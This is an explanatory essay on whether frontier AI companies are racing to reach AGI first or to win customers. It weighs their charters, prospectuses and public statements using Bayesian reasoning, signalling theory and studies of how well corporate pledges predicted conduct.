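# What frontier AI developers say they are racing for, and how far their words can be trusted

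## The five companies and the two prizes they might be racing for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Journalists, politicians and the companies' own leaders often say they are in a race. Some of the companies' leaders say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. The companies also sell subscriptions and advertising, sign contracts with businesses and answer to investors.

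The companies might be racing to reach AGI or superintelligence before anybody else, or racing for customers. The two races look much alike from outside, because both require more computing power, more researchers and quicker releases. The companies have described their aims in charters, announcements, interviews, share offerings and private emails that a court case later made public, and some of these sources are much better evidence than others.

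### Who the companies are

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it took its present form in October 2025, with a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time, though it owns only a minority of the shares. At the reorganization it held 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The company earns its money mainly from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models.

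A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a legal duty to look beyond its shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one too. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty doesn't fix how much weight each gets, so a board has wide discretion over how much money to give up for the public purpose.

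A company files a Form S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The main part of the form, the prospectus, describes the company's business, finances and risks to prospective buyers. The company is legally liable for material misstatements in the prospectus, a risk that claims made on a podcast seldom carry.

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to start Anthropic in 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders do not control the company, because the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects the majority of the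 board. Anthropic makes its money by selling its Claude models, mainly to businesses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. Alphabet is an ordinary listed corporation and gets most of its income from advertising.

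So does Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg co-founded as Facebook in 2004. Since June 2025, its AI groups have worked under one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. When Goldman (2025) reported the change in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Meta's advertising was bringing in more than $40 billion a quarter, enough to pay for a great deal of AI research that earns nothing yet.

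Elon Musk founded xAI in early 2023. In March 2025 it took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and on February 2, 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired both. SpaceX is a Texas corporation that sold shares to the public in June 2026. Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after that sale, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus. The AI lab became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

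xAI has lost money for most of its existence. Its operating loss was $1.6 billion in 2024 and $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI*. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. The segment covers the chatbot Grok, the social network X, and computing capacity that SpaceX leases to Anthropic and Google, so some of that revenue comes from xAI's direct competitors.

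These differences in income matter when interpreting what the companies say about money. Alphabet and Meta can fund AI from advertising for years, and SpaceX has its Starlink satellite internet business. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund their AI work, so they need paying customers or investors whatever they ultimately want.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

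When a race to AGI would be over depends on who is defining AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, notes that many definitions are in use and distinguishes a weak sense from a full one. AGI in the weak sense performs tasks at about the level of an average person, while in the full sense it does roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or better, without help or oversight.

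OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition and still be very bad at many things people do, as long as it outperformed them at most paid work.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed ranking systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the levels. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A general system that only matched the median skilled adult would count as Competent AGI, but it could fall well short of OpenAI's definition because it need not outperform people at most paid work. Two companies using different definitions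 could therefore announce AGI a year apart and both be right.

The term AGI also matters in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* that Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, through 2032, and that an independent panel has to verify that a model is AGI.

Superintelligence is even vaguer. Goldman found that it has no agreed formal definition but typically means intelligence that vastly surpasses people in virtually all domains, from scientific creativity to social skills. Since October 2026 the term has also had a much looser official use. Sunil (2026) reported in *Musk to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI after Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ push* that President Trump had directed US federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". SpaceX now calls its whole AI segment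 "Super Intelligence", including the leased computers and the social network. Four months earlier, the glossary in its draft prospectus had entries for "lunar mass driver" and for a civilization that harnesses the full energy of its star, but none for AGI or superintelligence. The new label is poor evidence that the company's aim has changed.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own progress by doing the research that produces more capable AI, might lead from AGI to superintelligence. In the usual account, given in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), once an AGI can do research as well as any human, its owner can run many copies and divide among them the work of building a stronger one. A partial version already exists, though it is a long way from a loop that runs without people. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice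 as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

### First arrival and market share

First arrival is the aim of reaching AGI or superintelligence before rivals, in the belief that being first brings a lasting or even decisive advantage. The main reason for this belief is recursive self-improvement. Suppose two labs follow the same path, with one three months behind. If their models double in capability once a year, by whatever measure, the leader's models are about 19% better, which many customers would hardly notice. If AI-run research has cut the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes its models eight times as capable.

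This arithmetic doesn't show whether anyone could turn an eightfold lead into a permanent one. The laggard might copy the leader's methods or hire away its staff, and improvement might slow as the easy gains run out. The arithmetic also holds only if the leader keeps pressing ahead. A leader that stopped for three months to test its models would lose the whole lead, which is why people who care about safety worry about the belief that getting there first matters.

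Profit aside, a developer may also want to be first because it fears what a particular rival would do with AGI. Such a developer could accept losing to someone it trusted. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. That promise makes sense if OpenAI had this motive, but very little sense for a company that only wants to win.

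Racing for market share means trying to win customers, revenue and profit. Several companies can divide this prize, and they compete for it again every year, so a company can do well in second place or after a late start. In April 2026, Reuters described Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating the sale of AI to businesses, and SpaceX was telling prospective investors that it planned to hire a sales force and pursue the same customers. Entering late is a reasonable plan if customers can switch suppliers and the first company to arrive doesn't take the whole market.

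It matters which prize the companies are after, because cheap rival models would shrink the profits in a race for market share, while a company determined to arrive first would continue for as long as someone funded it. Regulation that held every developer to the same pace would do more to calm a race to arrive first, since it would ease the fear that a less careful developer would win, and companies could still compete for customers with their existing models.

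### How each prize can serve the other

Few developers present the two prizes as alternatives. In practice, one tends to be the means to the other, and either can be the means.

Revenue can be the means to AGI. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, written in late 2024, OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares, and that it had to become "an enduring company". Its stated goal was still AGI that benefits everyone. If that account is honest, OpenAI cares about customers mainly as a source of funds, but it will chase them as hard as any other software company either way.

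AGI, or very capable AI short of it, can be a means to revenue. SpaceX, for example, estimated in its filing that it could address markets worth up to $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion in AI, of which $22.7 trillion was in AI for businesses. Such figures assume that a company captures every possible customer, and Reuters points out that they are not forecasts (Uber claimed a $5.7 trillion market when it went public in 2019). Still, SpaceX was presenting AI as a product to sell to companies. AGI could bring in revenue the same way, since a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is how OpenAI defines AGI, would be about the most saleable product anyone could make.

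Other developers say they race only so that someone less careful does not win. Anthropic's origin is the standard example. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that several former employees said the founders left OpenAI primarily because they felt its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic describes its purpose as a "race to the top", in which it pushes its rivals to compete on safety by proving that a careful company can succeed commercially.

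Any developer can reason this way, which is a problem because each new entrant that distrusts the others gives them one more rival to distrust. Outsiders may also disagree about which company is the careful one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. And to have any influence, a developer with this motive still has to stay near the front, which takes computing power and therefore money, so it ends up acting much like a company that wants the money for its own sake.

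Recursive self-improvement links the two prizes more closely. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. On this account, the process that would make arriving first so valuable is also what Anthropic needs to keep its customers. An investor who cares only about returns and an employee who cares only about reaching AGI safely before a reckless rival could therefore support the same research budget.

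The two prizes sometimes conflict. A company could keep its strongest model in-house to speed up its own research, and give up the sales. It could also rent scarce computing power to a competitor, as SpaceX does, and earn money but leave less for its own lab. Even SpaceX's choice is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing power xAI could have used itself.

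## When a statement of aims is evidence of motive

A company's statement of its aims is evidence of its motive only if a company with a different motive would be less likely to make it. OpenAI says it wants AGI to benefit everyone. A company determined to reach AGI first might well say this, but a company that mainly wanted customers might too, because customers, recruits and legislators all like to hear it.

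Asking how likely each sort of company would be to make a given statement of aims is often more useful than asking whether the statement is sincere, as people usually do, because anyone can try to estimate that likelihood without knowing what a company's leaders privately think.

### Comparing what the two motives predict

Most of the five companies probably want both prizes to some degree. Here, a company's motive counts as first arrival if it would give up customers and revenue to reach AGI or superintelligence sooner, and as market share if it would make the opposite choice. Bayes' rule then gives the amount by which a statement should change someone's belief:

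odds after = odds before × (probability of the statement under first arrival ÷ probability of the statement under market share)

Suppose that 90% of companies that want to build AGI first would say in their mission statement that they are building it for humanity, and that 80% of companies that want market share would say the same. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Someone who began with even odds between the two motives should now put the probability that the company wants to be first at 53%, so the statement is almost no evidence of motive.

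Suppose the company gives up revenue by keeping its best model off the market for a year so that only its own researchers can use it. Perhaps 30% of companies racing to be first would do this, and 5% of the others. The ratio is 6, which raises the probability that the company is racing to be first from 50% to 86%. The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio, so it doesn't matter that most companies racing to be first wouldn't do this either.

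With the same numbers, the probability that the mission line is missing is 0.1 if the developer's motive is to arrive first and 0.2 otherwise, so its absence lowers belief in that motive from 50% to 33%. The absence of a routine phrase can therefore be much more informative than its presence. The absence of the expensive act is weaker evidence. Its probabilities are 0.7 and 0.95, so it lowers belief only to 42%.

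A company that has settled on a public message repeats it in every blog post and interview, whatever its motive, so counting each repetition as new evidence overstates the case. Treating ten similar mission lines as independent would multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times, or by about 3.25 in total, and raise the probability that the motive is first arrival to 76%. If the later nine lines were certain to follow from the first, the probability should stay at 53%, where the first line put it. Real cases fall somewhere in between, probably nearer 53%.

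People who start with different probabilities will still disagree at the end. A sceptic who gives a 20% chance that the motive is to arrive first should move to 22% after the mission line and to 60% after the expensive act. The sceptic can still agree with someone who began at even odds about which piece of evidence deserved more weight. The method's weakness is that somebody has to guess the probabilities. Its main use is to make people guess how likely the statement would be under the other motive, because it's tempting to stop after noticing that it fits one.

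### Cheap talk, costly signals and decoupling

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it proves false. Cheap talk can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much it can carry when the speaker knows a quantity that the listener doesn't and wants the listener to overestimate it.

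Their main example can be recast with a lab and an investor. The lab knows how close it is to AGI on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The investor wants an accurate estimate, while the lab wants the investor's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The investor can't believe precise claims, because the lab would exaggerate every one of them, but rough claims can still be informative. In the most informative equilibrium, the lab says "far off" below 0.3 and "close" above it, and the investor estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the corresponding range. A lab at exactly 0.3 has no reason to prefer either message, because it wants the investor to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the lab wants to inflate the estimate by 0.25 or more, the investor learns nothing even from rough claims.

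In this model, how far a listener can trust a statement depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. A lab that tells a recruit "we work on AGI here, and you won't like it if you want to build advertising tools" has some reason to be accurate, since a badly matched recruit will leave. A lab that tells a legislator the same thing while asking for a subsidy has much less reason to be accurate.

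A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too costly for someone who lacked the motive it suggests. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) illustrates how such signals work with education. Suppose employers can't observe ability, and pay 2 to workers they think are able and 1 to everyone else. A year of education costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with a year and a half of education, an able worker will get it, spending 0.75 to gain 1, but a less able worker won't, because it would cost 1.5 for the same gain. Employers can then tell the two apart even if the education taught them nothing.

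The signal works because it is harder for one kind of worker to send than for the other. A large expense is not enough by itself. A company that wants to serve a billion customers needs a data centre costing tens of billions of dollars as much as a company that wants to train the first AGI does. If both would build it with a probability of 0.9, building it is not evidence of which prize the company prefers.

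Dammann and Lawrence (2024) argue in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* that a pledge alone can be a costly signal. They studied a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, in which 181 chief executives committed themselves to serving employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Signers who later act against the statement risk public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. Insincere signers are more likely to act against it, so signing does them more harm on average.

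This argument depends on outsiders noticing when a company breaks its word. They would find it hard to tell whether a company had failed to make AGI benefit humanity, because nobody has agreed when AGI will have arrived or what sharing its benefits would require. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI is easier to check, but OpenAI would have to give something up only if such a project appeared and OpenAI kept its word.

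An organization's practice can also differ widely from its stated purpose without anybody lying. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organizations adopt the policies, offices and goals that people around them consider proper, because this brings legitimacy and resources. The formal rules often get in the way of daily work, so managers keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers do this by avoiding close inspection, leaving a lot to the discretion of staff and assuming that everyone is acting in good faith. An AI company might have a sincere mission statement and a hard-working safety committee while its product managers' bonuses depend on weekly user numbers. A test for decoupling is therefore whether the stated purpose affects budgets, pay and promotions.

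### How the audience shapes a statement

The five companies adapt what they say to what they want from each audience. Their statements to recruits are among the more informative, for the reason already given, but they are limited as evidence of motive. A lab that cared only about revenue would want the same few researchers as a lab that wanted to build AGI, and it would have to offer them work on AGI because many of them want to do it.

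Investors want returns, so a company raising money will present AGI as a source of revenue even if its leaders care about AGI for other reasons. Legal liability for a prospectus discourages false claims, but it also encourages lawyers to list every risk they can think of. A warning that the company may put its mission ahead of profit could deter a few buyers, but it also protects the company if shareholders later complain that it did so. The warning is therefore weaker evidence of devotion to the mission than it looks.

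Developers tell regulators about public dangers and foreign competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the lobbying behind US AI policy, recalls that Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in what the article calls a publicity stunt aimed at the Chinese government. The warning and the jog each suited what Facebook needed from its audience at the time, so neither reveals much about what Zuckerberg thought of China.

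A company might announce that it is close to superintelligence to discourage rivals or attract their staff. But if it really were close, and cared mainly about getting there first, it would have a good reason to keep quiet so that rivals didn't hurry to catch up. Loud claims of a lead may therefore fit a search for customers and capital slightly better than a race to get there first.

Witnesses in court can face penalties for lying, but the parties want to win. Emails sent years before a lawsuit weren't written to win it, although the people who wrote them were usually trying to persuade somebody, perhaps a donor or a co-founder. Lawyers also choose which emails to show the judge.

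One useful check is whether a statement reaches two audiences with opposed interests at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that speaking publicly to both can make a speaker more credible than speaking privately to either, because an exaggeration that pleases one may do damage with the other. For example, when an AI company publicly tells investors that its technology is about to replace most office workers, legislators and voters hear the claim too, and it may alarm them.

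### Whether a company can have one motive

All five companies contain people who want different things. A researcher may have joined to build AGI, a sales manager to earn a commission and a safety specialist to slow development down. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) that majorities in a group can hold a set of views that no individual member holds, and that these views can contradict each other. So a company's motive can't always be equated with what most of its decision-makers want.

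Imagine a board of three directors who agree that the company should sacrifice revenue for speed only if AGI is close and being first would be decisive. One director believes both things. Another believes AGI is close but being first would bring little. The third believes being first would be decisive but AGI is decades away. A majority believes AGI is close, and a different majority believes being first would be decisive, yet two of the three directors vote against sacrificing revenue. The company could truthfully put both beliefs in its charter and then behave like a company that wants market share, which an outsider would probably call hypocrisy.

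For this reason it's safer to treat a company's motive as a pattern in its choices, especially the choices that force it to give something up. Motive in this sense doesn't require everyone in the company to share a purpose. It also follows that a statement is better evidence when the speaker controls the decisions. Elon Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX, so his aims are a fairly good guide to what xAI will do, if we can find out what they are. A statement by the head of one lab inside Alphabet is a poorer guide to how Alphabet will divide its money between AI research and Google's other businesses.

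Even a chief executive's signature may bind the company less than it appears to. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two corporate law scholars, found earlier that almost none of the chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable statement had asked their boards for approval. If they had expected the statement to change how their companies worked, they would presumably have consulted their boards, which hire and fire them.

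### Rival readings of AGI talk

The simplest reading of AGI talk is that the speakers mean it. The best evidence is that the talk came before the products. DeepMind and OpenAI both started years before they had chatbots to sell, and a group that wanted only software revenue had easier ways to get it. But early labs still had to win over donors and researchers, which gave them another reason to talk about AGI. And even if OpenAI's founders were sincere when they started it as a nonprofit in 2015, that is weak evidence about the company now that it has commercial investors, because taking their money can change what people are able to do about their beliefs, even if the beliefs stay the same.

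Critics more often treat AGI as a sales device. Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* argues that Altman's warnings about existential risk gave the industry its own story about the dangers of AI, which it needed to draw attention away from complaints about existing products. In its view, a distant catastrophe was ideal because it gave people no reason to avoid adopting AI now. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) similarly treats promises of paradise and warnings of doom as two forms of the same hype, since both exaggerate the product's power.

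AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) focuses more on the effect of such talk. When people treat AGI or superintelligence as humanity's destiny, it becomes a more urgent question than democratic governance, environmental limits or corporate accountability. The subtitle of the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes much the same point by calling AGI "the argument to end all arguments". A company clearly benefits if its aim is treated as more important than everyone else's objections. But people often benefit from beliefs they sincerely hold, so the benefit doesn't show that the belief is false or insincere.

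Disconnect adds that the AGI scenario is science fiction. That claim has become harder to defend now that AI speeds up the labs' own research. It also bears less on motive than it might seem, because people can sincerely pursue something impossible.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a milder version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and institutions had to adapt to them. If they are right, reaching some threshold first would bring little lasting power, and the winners would be the companies that got their tools into the most workplaces. But this would give a company a reason to pursue market share only if its leaders agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor. Leaders who disagreed, mistakenly in that case, could still race towards AGI.

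People often answer the charge of hype by saying that companies wouldn't spend so much on something empty. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* attributes the hundreds of billions of dollars in spending partly to AI's fit with the big firms' existing cloud businesses, and partly to customer demand that suppliers said they couldn't meet. This is a decent answer to anyone who thinks the technology is worthless. As evidence of motive, however, it points towards market share, since cloud income and unmet demand would justify the spending even for a company that wasn't pursuing AGI.

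Other critics focus on the race itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people were increasingly describing AI development as a race. They said this language also reflected real shifts in strategy, with industry labs competing for a small pool of researchers and countries such as China announcing ambitious goals. They worried that both the race narrative and an actual race could do harm, for example by encouraging corner-cutting.

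Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical, calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". An article in *Transformer*, which draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives examples of companies that gained from telling this story. The *New Yorker* reported that Altman had warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and had argued that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

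Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and its competitors include Chinese labs.

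This pattern makes the rhetoric poor evidence of a wish to arrive first, since a company seeking contracts or lighter regulation would use it too. It doesn't show that the speakers are insincere, and the Transformer article itself accepts that some are true believers with legitimate concerns. (Its readers should allow for interests here as well. The publication discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million.)

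The argument from China also applies only to the race between countries. The article points out that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. If so, Americans may be wrong about that race, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could still be racing each other, whatever Beijing plans. Similarly, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that a race needs a finish line and AI has none, and that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors. These are good reasons to doubt that the first company to arrive would keep its lead, but the companies' leaders may not share those doubts.

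Finally, the speakers may be deceiving themselves. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves partly to deceive others, because someone who believes a story shows fewer signs of lying. Leaders of AI labs have a strong motive to believe that the world will be safer if their own company wins the race, since the belief allows them to become rich and powerful with a clear conscience. But one can say this about any belief that benefits the person who holds it. Self-deception would be a more convincing explanation if a company's beliefs changed whenever its interests did, without new evidence. Apart from that, a self-deceived leader would say the same things as a sincere one, in public and in private, and would behave differently mainly when acting on the belief required a sacrifice.

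### How well company statements have predicted conduct

The Business Roundtable statement is a good test case because many companies made the same promise on the same day, and several researchers then checked what happened. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) looked for evidence that would show whether the statement was a real commitment or public relations. They collected more than 600 documents, covering the two years after the statement, from 128 US public companies that had signed it.

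Of these companies, 105 amended their corporate governance guidelines, the documents in which boards usually describe whom they serve. Only nine changed the wording about corporate purpose, and 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders. When shareholders of 26 of the companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement, every company opposed them, and most said signing had not required any changes. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found no company that tied directors' pay to how it treated employees or any other group besides shareholders.

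The companies' unchanged guidelines are weaker evidence than their directors' pay. Almost 70% of the US public companies that signed are incorporated in Delaware, where, as Dammann and Lawrence point out, courts firmly hold that directors must serve shareholders. A company that meant the statement might still have kept its old guidelines on a lawyer's advice, so the unchanged wording is likely whether or not the company was sincere. But a committed company could have linked a small part of directors' pay to employee safety, for example, and argued that this was good for shareholders too. The study's main limit is that it examines only documents, so it can't show whether the companies treated their workers better. It also has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign.

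Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the conduct of 141 of the original signers with that of 3,961 other listed companies, weighted so that as a group they resembled the signers in size, profitability, growth and other financial features. Their main measure came from a database of penalties above $5,000 imposed by more than 50 federal agencies, many of them for unsafe workplaces, underpaid staff or pollution. They found that in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement, a signer was 21.2 percentage points more likely than its peers to have committed a violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones, and it didn't shrink after the companies signed.

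Signers also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue and spent more on lobbying. The 59 companies that signed later, after seeing the public reaction, did not differ from non-signers on violations or emissions, but the analysis could include only 40 of them, too few to conclude much.

We can't tell from these results why the companies signed. The database includes only violations that an agency caught and punished, and agencies may watch famous companies more closely. Weighting adjusts only for the differences the researchers measured, and signers may have differed in other ways. One year is also a short time to reform a large company, especially when that year is 2020, although adding 2021 didn't change the result. Raghunandan and Rajgopal say that improvement might come later.

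Dammann and Lawrence reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They found that signers had higher ESG scores (commercial ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records) in most categories in both 2019 and 2021. Signers were also about 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Both teams found that signers had higher ratings, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite research showing that the ratings mostly track how much a company discloses and have little to do with its violations or emissions. Dammann and Lawrence reply, in effect, that a pledge that predicts the ratings is useful to investors who care about them. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how a company behaves. Leaving Russia is real conduct and so better evidence, though the effect is small, and the published regressions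 control for size and industry but not for how much business a company had in Russia to begin with. Overall, the sceptics have the better case. A broad promise with no penalty attached told people little about what large companies would do next.

The closest equivalent in AI is a set of eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, starting in July 2023. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

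The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7%. xAI never signed, so it has no score. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 22.9% according to the results section (the abstract gives 17%).

Companies got points for adequate public documentation, so these figures don't show the share of promises kept. Only one of the commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. Other points were too easy to get. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking, and Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two researchers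 scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them before discussing the rest, which suggests that the promises were vague.

The individual items are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage because it doubles as advertising. None met the researchers' standard for helping citizens understand the technology, and only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had real authority. The companies seem to have been most reliable at doing what they already had commercial reasons to do. The study can't confirm this, because it has no scores from before the commitments or for companies that didn't sign. It also can't show whether a company wants to arrive first or to win market share, since a company with either motive might want a reputation for safety.

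None of these studies tested a statement about AGI, and many of the Roundtable's signers are old companies with little in common with an AI lab. Still, the studies suggest that the invented figures of 0.9 and 0.8, if anything, overstated the value of a mission line as evidence of motive.

### Acts on which the two motives differ

Both races call for much the same spending and hiring, so the useful evidence comes from cases where a company can't fully pursue both prizes and has to choose.

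Even these choices can have other explanations. A company might hold back a model because the model is dangerous or too expensive to run, or lease out computers because it ordered too many. The table therefore lists the choices each motive makes more likely, and several acts that point to the same motive are stronger evidence than one.

| Choice | More likely under first arrival | More likely under market share |
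|---|---|---|
| The company has a new model much stronger than anything on sale | Keeps it in-house to speed up research, and accepts the lost sales | Sells it as soon as it is safe and affordable to run |
| Computing power is scarce | Gives research priority and limits what customers can use | Gives paying customers priority, or leases capacity to a rival if the price is good |
| A profitable product does nothing for AGI research | Closes it or starves it of staff, unless research needs the money | Expands it |
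| Cheap rival models push prices down | Keeps spending on research for as long as someone will fund it | Cuts research that no longer pays |
| A rival takes a clear lead | Takes large risks to catch up, or helps the rival if it trusts it | Settles for second place and competes on price or service |

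## Charters, mission statements and legal purposes

None of the five companies has a founding or governing text that makes either reaching AGI first or winning customers its goal. For Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, corporate law partly fills this gap, since directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders. Most of the texts are mission statements that a company with either motive would be willing to publish, so they are weak evidence of its motive. They are better evidence where a company promised to give something up or later changed the wording.

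| Text | Short wording | Prize | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | AGI, possibly built by someone else; nothing about customers | California and Delaware, to an uncertain extent |
| OpenAI's corporate purpose (2025) | The same | AGI; nothing about being first or about customers | The OpenAI Foundation and both states |
| OpenAI's principles (2026) | AI "in the hands of as many people as possible" | Wide use of AI; nothing about being first | Nobody outside OpenAI |
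| Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (2021, later reworded) | "long term benefit of humanity" | Neither | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through the board, and larger shareholders |
| Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) | No single mission line | A place near the front, for safety research; little about customers | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's mission | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Neither | Nobody outside Alphabet |
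| Meta's company mission | "Build the future of human connection" | Neither, and nothing about AI | Nobody outside Meta |
| xAI's mission | "Understand the universe" | Neither | Nobody outside SpaceX |

### OpenAI's nonprofit purpose and its tax filings

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes another line from the announcement, about building "value for everyone rather than shareholders". The founders wanted OpenAI to become a leading lab because they thought that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important for a leading research institution to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. That is a reason to be near the front, though not necessarily first.

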